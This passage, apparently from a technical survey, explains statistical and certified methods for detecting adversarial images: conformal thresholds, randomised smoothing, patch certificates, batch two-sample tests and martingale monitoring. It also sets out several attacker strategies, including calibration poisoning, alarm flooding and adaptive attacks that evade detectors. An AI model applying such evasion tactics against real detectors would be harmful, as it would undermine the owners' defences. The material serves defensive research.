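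The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are clean, at or below a chosen level. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times that level, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With ten uploads and a level of 20%, the cut-offs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.035, 0.052 and 0.20, the procedure flags four uploads, because the fourth p-value is below its cut-off of 0.08 and all later ones are above theirs.

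Conformal p-values complicate this because they all come from the same calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works because this kind of dependence between p-values doesn't harm it, although it does make some tests of a whole batch fail. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. For an owner who wants assurance about a single calibration set, they also provide adjusted p-values that, with probability 1 − δ, are valid at every cut-off at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

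Finding one attack among many uploads takes a very large calibration set. With 10,000 uploads and a level of 10%, a lone attack needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs. If 50 attacks stand out together, a p-value of 0.0005 is enough, and 1,999 calibration inputs could suffice.

Limiting the share of alarms that are false also does not limit their number, and an attacker can exploit this. On a night with 10,000 ordinary uploads and no attacks, every alarm would be false, so a 10% limit allows the procedure to raise any alarms on at most 10% of such nights. If an attacker adds 1,000 crude attacks that all get tiny p-values, the cut-off rises to about 1%. The procedure then also flags about 100 ordinary uploads, which delays legitimate users even though only about 9% of the alarms are false.

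### When ordinary inputs change

All of these guarantees assume that later inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Wan and Yang tested what happens when they don't. They calibrated each detector on ImageNet photographs with a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, then ran it on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. They also recalibrated each detector on 3,000 satellite images and ran it again. The attack was PGD-40 at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255.

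| Detector | FPR, ImageNet threshold | FPR, recalibrated | TPR, ImageNet threshold | TPR, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95% | 0.20% | 84.16% | 28.71% |
| ResidualDiag | 34.90% | 0.30% | 93.07% | 31.68% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.00% | 0.45% | 8.91% | 52.48% |
| CSR | 0.05% | 0.20% | 89.11% | 97.03% |
| TTP | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| VoteAlign | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

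GeoLID flagged more than half of the ordinary satellite images, over a hundred times its limit for false alarms. Its 84% detection rate came mostly from flagging so many images. Recalibrating the threshold fixed the false alarms, but GeoLID then caught 29 of the 101 successful attacks.

Defend-CLIP's ImageNet threshold, by contrast, was too high for satellite images, so it raised no false alarms but missed nine in ten attacks. An owner who monitors only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks. The detectors that compare an image with an edited copy of itself, including feature squeezing, all had false alarm rates under 0.5%, perhaps because each image partly serves as its own reference.

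If a detector is recalibrated often on recent inputs, some of those inputs may be attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that outliers hidden in the calibration set usually push the FPR well below its target and substantially reduce detection. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are attacks that score above every ordinary input. With a 1% target, the detector flags a new attack of the same kind only if it ranks in the top 10 of the 51 attacks (the new one plus the 50 in the calibration set), which happens about 20% of the time. An attacker who can add inputs to the calibration set can therefore raise the threshold before attacking.

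*ASAT* (2025) reduces this risk by having people label some of the incoming inputs and re-estimating the threshold as their answers arrive. This keeps the FPR under its limit throughout. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reduces the risk without needing human labels. It uses the p-values to estimate what share of recent inputs are outliers, without identifying which ones, and corrects the percentile accordingly. It also calculates each batch's threshold only from earlier batches, so an input can't influence its own verdict.

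### Other ways to lose the guarantee

Choosing a detector on the same inputs used to calibrate it can push false alarms above the limit. Suppose a designer calibrates 20 versions of a detector on the same inputs and keeps the one that catches the most attacks. That version may have caught the most because its threshold was, by chance, too low. If each version has a 5% chance of exceeding the false-alarm limit and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 64%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes a similar case as an exercise, in which choosing the better of just two models on the calibration data voids the guarantee.

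The safest course is to finish the detector before calibrating it on fresh inputs. Wan and Yang fixed everything else in VoteAlign before setting its threshold, but they mention that earlier reports had used the same images, so earlier results could have influenced the design. A designer with no fresh inputs can divide δ by the number of detector versions and then pick any of them. For 20 versions and a 1% limit, this raises the minimum number of calibration inputs from 299 to 597.

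A single threshold limits only the average false positive rate, so a detector that averages 1% might flag hardly any clean photographs of cats but 5% of those of trucks. Setting a separate threshold for each class solves this, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conformal guarantee then holds within each class. But each class needs its own calibration set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Wan and Yang's 50,000 photographs amount to about 50 per class, which is too few even for a 5% limit at δ = 5%. For a 1% limit, the rule needs 299 photographs per class, and about 50 of the 1,000 classes could still exceed the limit because each has up to a 5% chance of doing so. Keeping all of them under the limit with 95% confidence takes 986 photographs per class.

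Attackers can also exploit small calibration groups. If a class has fewer than 99 calibration inputs, a conformal detector with a 1% false-alarm target never flags anything in that class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can steer the classifier towards such a class.

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so they aren't independent, and 300 of them contain much less information than 300 separate photographs. Suppose the frames come from 30 short clips and all the frames in a clip get the same score. For a 1% limit, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score, and the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds the limit is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, instead of the 5% expected with independent inputs. Taking one frame from each of 299 clips would be better.

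Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeable inputs are enough to guarantee the average FPR, but a guarantee for a particular calibration set requires independent draws. Suppose every photograph from a camera scores high on foggy days and low on clear ones. The conformal FPR may be 1% when averaged over days, yet an owner who calibrates on a clear day could get alarms on nearly every image taken in fog.

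The inputs used to set the threshold must also match the runtime inputs in less obvious ways, such as the length of time they cover. Some of the intrusion detectors in *Where the Numbers Come From* score each part of a system by its highest reading over a period. A longer period gives more chances for a high reading, so a threshold set on a short period may be too low for a long one.

### Why missed attacks have no such limit

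Mathematically, an owner could also apply the Neyman–Pearson rule to attacks, to limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. With 299 independent successful attacks, the owner could set the threshold just below the lowest score and be 95% confident of missing at most 1% of attacks from the same source. Wan and Yang derive limits on missed attacks from this kind of sample, which they call an attack audit. The limits hold only if future attacks resemble the sample.

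Ordinary inputs usually resemble earlier ones because the people who send them aren't trying to defeat the threshold. But an attacker can study the detector, including its threshold, and choose an input that scores just below it, so no sample collected beforehand represents that choice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* calibrates on clean images alone, on the grounds that the distribution of attacks is unknown.

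A limit on false alarms therefore guarantees nothing about missed attacks, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* also states for unsafe text. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies every rule in this section but misses every attack. Lowering the limit helps the attacker, because it raises the threshold and so widens the range of scores that raise no alarm. To limit missed attacks without assuming how the attacker behaves, the owner needs a proof that covers every alteration within a budget.

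## Guarantees that every attack within a budget is flagged

A proof that covers unseen attacks needs a fact that holds for every image within the budget, usually a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image changes. If a small alteration can move the scores only a little, an attacked image can't get far past the boundary between two classes, and a detector can reject every image that close to a boundary. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) described an early detector of this kind and noted that it may also flag some ordinary images, though in practice the number may be large.

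### The margin bound

The margin q(x) of an image x is the gap between the classifier's highest class score and the second highest. If "truck" scores 3.2 and "car" scores 2.7, the margin is 0.5. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change. For any two images,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where f(x) is the list of class scores and both lengths are ℓ2. With L = 1, moving an image by 0.5 moves its list of scores by at most 0.5.

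Zhang and colleagues use L to limit the margin of a successful attack. Suppose the classifier labels the original input x "truck", and an attacker changes x by at most ε to get x̂, which the classifier labels "car".

1. On x, "truck" leads "car" by at least q(x). On x̂, "car" leads "truck" by at least q(x̂).
2. The attack has therefore changed the gap between the two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂). Part of this change, a, is the fall in the "truck" score, and the rest, b, is the rise in the "car" score.
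3. The whole list of scores moved by at most L·ε, so a² + b² ≤ (L·ε)². Under that limit a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it √2·L·ε.

This gives

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margins of the original and the attacked image add up to at most 0.71. The detector receives only the incoming image, so it can't compute the original's margin, q(x). But that margin is never negative, so the attacked image's margin is at most 0.71. If the detector rejects every image with a margin up to 0.71, it catches every successful attack within the budget.

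Halving the threshold to 0.35 gives a weaker guarantee that may be enough. If the detector would accept the original, it rejects an attacked version, because the original's margin is above 0.35 and the attacked version's margin is therefore below 0.35. The table shows three originals.

| Margin of the original | Largest margin an attack can reach | Rejecting up to 0.71 | Rejecting up to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
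| 0.10 | 0.61 | Rejects the original and every attack | Rejects the original but may accept an attack |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | Rejects the original and every attack | Accepts the original and rejects every attack |
| 0.80 | No attack can change the label | Accepts the original | Accepts the original |

The 0.71 threshold unnecessarily refuses the image with a margin of 0.50, which the lower threshold answers and still protects. The higher threshold is only needed for images like the one with a margin of 0.10. Under Tramèr's definition, refusing the original is already a failure. But an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will look for images with such small margins, so an owner facing that kind of attacker needs the higher threshold.

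Zhang and colleagues' fully certified detector uses the higher threshold, √2·L·ε, and runs on SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1. It rejected 10.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. Halving the threshold has the same effect as halving the budget, so at a budget of 0.5 the lower threshold should reject between 10.5% and 31.5% of ordinary images, and the same share of photographs would have no protection.

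These false-positive rates may be too low. An image's certified radius, the distance within which its label provably can't change, is q/(√2·L), where q is its margin. The radius is below ε exactly when the margin is below √2·L·ε, so on the same network, flagging by radius and flagging by margin should flag the same images. Yet when Zhang and colleagues flagged images by SortNet's own certified radius, the false-positive rate was higher, at 59.0% for a budget of 0.3 and 86.0% for 0.5. They present their method's lower rates as an advantage, but perhaps the two calculations scaled the margin differently. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to plan with the higher figures.

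### Ordinary classifiers, where nobody knows L

For a standard network, nobody can compute a useful value of L. One can bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, but the product grows very quickly. If each of 16 layers can at most double a difference, the product is 65,536, and at a budget of 0.1 the threshold would be over 9,000. No image has a margin that large, so the detector would reject everything.

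Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each incoming image z. Their simpler detector, which I'll call the search detector, works as follows.

1. It attacks z itself, taking up to ten gradient steps within ε to try to change the label, and stops if the label changes. Call the result z′.
2. It measures how far the label's lead over its best rival fell between z and z′, and estimates L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε). Here q(z′) is the lead of z's label at z′, which is negative if the label has changed.
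3. It puts L′ into the bound, with z′ in place of the unseen original, and flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

The right-hand side of that test equals q(z) − q(z′), so the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The estimate of L cancels out, and the detector flags an image exactly when its own attack changes the label. This rule can be justified without a Lipschitz constant. If z is an attacked image, its original lies within ε of it and has a different label, so the detector misses the attack only if its ten-step search fails to find a label change within ε.

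The other version, the centroid detector, also climbs from z towards images with a higher margin. It takes into account how far it travelled, because an image near a boundary has further to climb. Given the same search result, it flags everything the search detector flags, and sometimes a little more.

The table gives the centroid detector's results against BIM on VGG16, a standard CIFAR-10 network. The certified share is the percentage of successful attacks that the detector flags and that meet a condition in Zhang and colleagues' proof.

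| ℓ2 budget | TPR | FPR | Certified share | FPR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 32.2% |

The search detector also caught every BIM attack, with certified shares of 63% to 83%. Both detectors caught at least 98.8% of FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

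At a budget of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, the centroid detector rejects nearly every ordinary photograph because the classifier is so easy to fool. The detector flags any image whose label it can change, so its false positive rate roughly equals the share of ordinary photographs whose labels an attacker could change. At that budget, the paper's strongest attack fooled this VGG16 classifier on 98.5% of photographs.

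Adversarial training moves ordinary photographs further from the class boundaries, so it cuts the false positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2% while the true positive rate stays above 99%. But it requires retraining the classifier, which many owners can't do.

A better classifier also helps. With ViT-B/16, a standard ImageNet network, the centroid detector's FPR was 3.6% at a budget of 0.1 and 26.6% at 1.0. These budgets are very small for images with about 150,000 values, though. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than a tenth of one 8-bit step.

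### What the certified share measures

The condition for the certified share is L′ ≥ L*, where

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2·‖x̂ − x‖)

is the smallest constant for which the margin bound holds for that original and that attack. Computing L* takes the original x. In a test, the evaluator has x, but at runtime the owner has only the incoming image and can't check the condition. No individual verdict on a standard network therefore comes with a certificate.

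A certified share of 80% also doesn't mean that 80% of photographs are safe from every attack within the budget. The detector recomputes L′ for every image, so meeting the condition on one attack proves nothing about a different attack on the same photograph. For an attack that uses the whole budget, the condition amounts to requiring that the detector's search reach a point where the wrong label trails by at least q(x), which guarantees only an alarm that the evaluator has already seen.

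The certified share depends on which attack the evaluator runs, so the proof doesn't cover all attacks. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that spends 100 steps looking for the wrong label with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, both detectors still caught every successful attack, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 30.5%.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.1, the search detector missed 12.6% of the successful adaptive attacks. These misses were only 1.8% of all attempts, because the attack rarely fooled the classifier at such a small budget. The centroid detector missed 1%. Neither figure is a worst case, since the attack was designed to produce a large margin. An attack designed to find images on which the ten-step search fails might evade detection more often.

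Zhang and colleagues can raise the certified share by trying several searches and keeping the largest L′. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this raised the search detector's share from 76.4% to 93.5% and its FPR by only two percentage points. At 0.5, the share reached 100%, but the FPR rose to about 98%, so the detector rejected almost every ordinary photograph.

### Networks trained to refuse

Another approach is to train a network with extra output classes that mean "refuse", and to prove that no alteration within the budget can make a wrong class score highest. Interval bound propagation, a common way to prove this, replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it and computes the resulting range at every layer. The proof succeeds if the right class or a refusal class scores higher than every wrong class throughout the final range.

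*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) reports CIFAR-10 results at much larger budgets than Zhang and colleagues used. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network with several refusal classes had a verified error of 61.45%, the share of images for which the proof failed. A more precise proof method lowered this to 57.55% for what appears to be the same network, so about four points of the error came from imprecision in the first method rather than real weaknesses in the network.

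The error on unaltered images was 56.72%, and at 16/255 it was 66.25%. The verified error at 16/255 was lower, at 62.81%, which is possible only if refusing an unaltered image doesn't count towards it. By Tramèr's stricter count, at least 66.25% of images would be failures.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take a majority vote. The noise added to each value in the image follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class that would win the vote with unlimited copies. The system certifies an image as follows.

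1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a larger, fresh set of n noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, use the binomial distribution to compute a lower limit p on the candidate's true share of the vote. The limit is too high with probability at most α.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with a certified radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

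Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98 because 97.6% of the area under a bell curve lies below the point 1.98 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose σ = 0.25, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, and the classifier labels 990 of the copies "truck". The observed share is 99.0%, but the lower limit is about 97.6%, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.49. If the classifier labels 995 copies "truck", the lower limit is about 98.4% and the radius is about 0.53. A detector that requires a radius of at least 0.5 would reject the image in the first case and accept it in the second.

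The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits the votes, which Cohen and colleagues proved is one with a flat boundary. If 97.6% of the noisy copies fall on the "truck" side of a flat boundary, the boundary is 1.98σ from the image, so an attacker has to move the image that far before "truck" loses its majority. Any other boundary that fits the same votes requires the attacker to move the image at least as far.

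The failure probability α refers only to the random noise. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the noise draws lead the system to return a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label can change. α isn't the probability that the image is an attack or that "truck" is wrong. The system can return a large radius even for an ordinary photograph that the smoothed classifier consistently mislabels. The 0.1% limit applies to each submission separately, so if an attacker can submit an image 1,000 times and the system draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one such failure could be as high as 63%.

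On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled 49% of photographs with a radius of at least 0.5, 37% with at least 1.0 and 12% with at least 3.0. A detector that accepts only images with a radius of at least 0.5 would therefore label about half of ordinary photographs correctly. As with the margin threshold, protection extends to twice that radius, so those photographs would be safe up to a budget of 1.0.

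Guaranteeing a large radius requires many copies. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius in the example can't exceed 0.62. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which raises the limit to about 0.95.

They also describe a quicker mode that returns a label without a radius. It compares the two most common classes and abstains unless the winner is clearly ahead. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two classes receiving votes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this mode abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Even if the system never gives a wrong answer, an attacker can force it to abstain by finding an alteration that splits the vote almost evenly.

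Smoothing protects only the label chosen by majority vote, so the system has to return that label. Zhang and colleagues instead used the certified radius to check the label of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and this check caught only 34% of attacks at a budget of 0.1. The noise probably often undid the attack, so the vote gave the right label with a radius large enough to pass the check, while the ordinary classifier's label was still wrong.

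The comparison also put smoothing at a disadvantage. It used 512 copies with σ = 0.25, which limits the radius to about 0.55 at α = 0.001. The detector therefore had to flag every image at budgets of 0.6 and above, where its reported FPR was 100%. On CIFAR-10, training the classifier on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, cut the FPR at a budget of 0.1 from 60.2% to 21.4%.

### Certificates for false alarms and for patches

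Some certificates cover ordinary inputs instead of attacks. Zhang and colleagues place the Certifiable Taboo Trap, from *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), in this group. They say it certifies that clean inputs don't raise an alarm, but that it may miss attacks. The 2020 paper instead describes a guarantee that the method detects adversarial inputs of certain ℓ∞ sizes, under an assumption about the data.

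In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one version caught 24.3% of PGD attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 70.3% at 0.02, with a false positive rate of 6.4%. A certificate against false alarms could suit an owner whose false alarms do serious harm, for instance by locking customers out.

Patches need a different proof because a sticker can change a few pixels completely. The usual method covers part of the image with a blank mask and classifies what remains. It repeats this with masks in enough positions that, wherever a patch up to a stated size appears, at least one mask hides it. Suppose every masked copy of an unaltered stop sign gets the label "stop". If someone adds a patch that makes the classifier label the full image "speed limit", the mask that hides the patch produces the same copy as before, which still gets the label "stop". The detector raises an alarm because the two labels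 disagree.

This fails if some masked copy of the unaltered image already gets a wrong label. The attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make every other copy agree on the same wrong label. HiCert, the detector in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), handles many of these cases by also raising an alarm if any masked copy's confidence is below a threshold. An image is protected if every masked copy of the unaltered image with a wrong label has confidence below that threshold. The attacker can't change the copy in which the mask hides the patch, so that copy will either disagree with the attacker's wrong label or still have low confidence.

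On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the best earlier method's certified accuracy was 9.1 points below the classifier's ordinary accuracy. HiCert reduced the gap to 0.1 points. In exchange, HiCert raises extra alarms on ordinary images that have a low-confidence copy, and a threshold of 100% would flag every image.

Computing HiCert's certificate also requires the unaltered image and its true label, so the owner does this before deployment and runs only the alarm check on live inputs. But unlike the certified share, the certificate covers every patch of the stated size, anywhere on a certified photograph. The owner knows what share of test photographs are protected this way, but not whether the next input comes from a protected photograph.

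### Attacks and inputs outside the proofs

Each of these proofs covers only attacks within its budget. The alteration that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon changed each value by about one 8-bit step, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.5 for a photograph of that size. This exceeds 1.0, the largest budget at which Zhang and colleagues tested their ImageNet detectors.

A proof for one distance may also be of little use for another. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the centroid detector to ℓ∞, it caught every attack at a budget of 2/255 but flagged 90.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A patch certificate doesn't cover a faint change to the whole picture, and rotating a photograph by a few degrees can exceed all of these budgets while leaving the object easy to recognise.

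Zhang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the classifier's answer, so their guarantee doesn't apply if the classifier was already wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier misreads as a no-speed-limit sign. The unaltered sign may raise an alarm, but an attacker could add a patch that silences the alarm without changing the wrong answer. HiCert covers some of these images because its certificate refers to the true label.

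Finally, an input can be wrong for the classifier even if nobody has altered it. A photograph of something that belongs to none of the classes may still get a high score for one of them, and if the margin is large enough, it passes every test based on distance from a boundary. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) treat this as a separate problem in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. They train the classifier to have low confidence on unusual inputs and on everything within an ℓ∞ distance of them, and use interval bounds to limit how high an attacker could push that confidence.

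## Judging batches and sequences instead of single inputs

The detectors described so far judge one input at a time, so an attacked image that looks only slightly unusual gets past them. Fifty such images are much easier to detect together, because averaging over them reduces random variation but preserves a shift they share.

Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and an attack raises the score by half a standard deviation on average. With a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that judges single images catches 13% of attacks. If it averages the scores of 50 images, the average varies a seventh as much as a single score, and the detector flags 97% of batches made up entirely of attacks.

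However, the verdict applies only to the group. An alarm indicates that something about the 50 images is unusual, but doesn't identify which of them are responsible. The 5% false alarm rate also applies to groups, so 10,000 ordinary uploads would cause about ten false alarms, each covering 50 uploads. The system also has to either hold back its answers until the group is complete or release them and detect any attack afterwards.

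Ordinary traffic also dilutes the signal. If only five of the 50 images are attacks, the average shifts by a tenth as much, and the detector flags about 10% of groups. Flagging 97% of groups again would take about 5,000 images per group, a hundred times as many.

### Comparing a window of inputs with a clean set

A two-sample test checks whether two groups could have come from the same source. Here, one group is a reference set of clean images and the other is a window of recent queries. The test needs a statistic that measures how different the groups are, and the usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

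MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

The kernel implicitly maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and the MMD is the distance between the average point of the images in the window and that of the reference images. If both groups come from the same source, images in the window resemble the reference images as much as they resemble each other, so the MMD is close to zero. Detectors usually apply the kernel to the classifier's feature vectors instead of to pixels.

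A permutation test then decides how large a value justifies an alarm.

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference set and window.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them and deal out a new "reference set" and "window" of the same sizes. Compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat step 2 R times, say 100.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real arrangement) / (R + 1), and raise an alarm if p is at most α.

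If the window is clean, the real arrangement is as likely as any shuffle of it. As with conformal p-values, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any statistic. With 100 shuffles and α = 5%, the detector raises an alarm only if four or fewer shuffles score at least as high as the real arrangement.

As a toy example, take five clean reference images and a window of three attacked ones. Suppose k is 0.9 for two clean images or two attacked images, and 0.1 for one clean and one attacked image. The real arrangement gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight images as the window, few enough to check them all.

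| Attacked images in the window | Arrangements | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 30 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.48 |

(The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each image's similarity to itself.) Only the real arrangement reaches 1.6, so p is 1/56, or 1.8%, and the detector raises an alarm. If the real window had held two attacked images and one clean one, six of the 56 arrangements would have tied for the highest value. Then p would have been 10.7%, and the detector would not have raised an alarm.

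### Small windows and diluted attacks

The MMD needs fairly large windows. *USAD* tested a version based on the classifier's features, with a false-alarm limit of 5% and windows made up entirely of attacks. This version flagged 91% of 100-image windows, 78% of 50-image windows and 59% of 20-image windows.

The USAD paper argues that the MMD responds mainly to shifts in the features' average position, whereas attacks often change other properties. It proposes two statistics to detect those other changes. *Variance discrepancy* measures each group's spread as one minus the average k between its members, then squares the difference between the two spreads. *Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the groups using the MMD formula. The idea is that an attacked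 image tends to lie near a class boundary, where noise disturbs its features more. USAD combines the two statistics and allows for the overlap between them.

Each statistic is insensitive to some differences between groups. In the toy example, both groups have a spread of 0.1, so the variance discrepancy is zero even though the MMD is large.

The table shows the share of attacked windows that each method flagged on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The "adaptive" columns show results for an attack also designed to lower the method's detection statistic.

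| Statistic | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features | 29% | – | 83% | – |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Against ordinary PGD, ten images were enough for USAD to flag every window. But when each window mixed ten attacked images with 40 clean ones, USAD flagged only 35% of windows. Variance discrepancy alone flagged 78%, probably because the covariance statistic barely responds when so few of the images are attacked and mostly adds noise. The older MMD statistic flagged 5%, no more than its false-alarm limit.

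Larger windows help, but detection can remain poor when attacks are rare. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacks making up a tenth of the window, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% to 96% as the window grew from 50 to 1,000 images. When attacks made up a twentieth, it rose from 15% to only 40%.

There are two reasons for this. First, halving the share of attacks roughly quadruples the data the test needs. Second, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), where n is the size of the reference set and m is the size of the window. The reference set in this test held 100 images, so the effective sample could never exceed 100, however long the window. An owner who expects diluted attacks needs to enlarge both the reference set and the window.

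### How strong was the adaptive attack?

USAD's 100% score against adaptive attacks is less reassuring than it looks because, as described earlier, the attack has no weight to balance fooling the classifier against lowering the statistic. The designers also say their iterative attacks ran for only five steps, compared with 80 in the tests of the verifier.

A separate test by USAD's designers suggests how much this matters. The detection rate with 50 images fell to 44.8% against a Carlini–Wagner attack that ran for 200 steps per image and included a term for evading the detector. The attacks differ in other ways too, since this one also minimizes the alteration. The alterations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.072, which is about a third of one 8-bit step per value if spread evenly. Saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files might therefore undo many of the attacks.

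The same attack evaded PFD, a recent single-input detector, every time. Judging a group therefore seems to make evasion harder, but an owner should plan on a detection rate closer to 45% than 100%. Even that rate depends on the attacker filling the whole window with adversarial inputs.

### Harmless changes also raise alarms

A two-sample test detects any difference that its statistic responds to, whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. A new camera or the first snow of winter could produce a positive result.

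USAD was tested on a mild change in the data using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of the clean windows and covariance discrepancy flagged 7.8%, both above the 5% limit. With the thresholds raised so that only 1% of those windows caused alarms, both statistics still caught more than 99% of PGD windows. This adjustment requires the owner to already have examples of the harmless change, and the next change may be different. A larger change can cause many more false alarms, as with GeoLID, which flagged more than half of the ordinary satellite images in the test described earlier.

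### Checking after every input

With a fixed window, the owner must choose between a quick verdict and a reliable one. Testing repeatedly as data arrive doesn't solve this by itself, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

A sequential test avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a fair game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the inputs are not exchangeable, meaning their order matters. Each new input gets a conformal p-value that ranks it against the earlier inputs. If the inputs are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

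Before seeing each p-value, the bettor chooses a payoff for every possible value, and the payoffs must average 1. For example, the bet could triple the wealth if p is at most 0.2 and halve it otherwise, since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If the next five p-values are 0.03, 0.15, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.11, the wealth goes from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5.

The detector raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth in a fair game still can't rise above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The owner can therefore check after every input, for as long as the system runs, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. MAPIE, a software library for conformal methods, uses the same idea to stop permutation tests early, when the wealth passes 20 or falls below 0.05.

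The bettor's wealth is called an exchangeability martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. The bettor may use only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale based on the full data can never change value if it has to be fair for every exchangeable source.

Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, apply this method to sequences of images. They compute the p-values from feature vectors, which they adjust using gradient-based attention and local intrinsic dimensionality to make the test more sensitive. They report that the test efficiently detects images from FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, which in their standard form are not designed to evade a detector.

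The test detects changes in the sequence, so it can miss attacks that were there from the start. If one input in ten is an attack on average, in random order from the first day, the sequence is exchangeable and the bettor can't expect to win. A two-sample test could still detect the attacks because its reference set is clean.

A long run of ordinary inputs also delays the detection of later attacks. With the bet above, 100 ordinary inputs would typically triple the wealth 20 times and halve it 80 times, leaving about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If 60% of attacks have p-values of at most 0.2, ten attacks would be enough to raise an alarm at the start, but about 95 would be needed after those 100 inputs. Some procedures solve this by measuring the wealth relative to its lowest point so far. They limit how often false alarms occur, but no longer guarantee a low probability of ever raising one.

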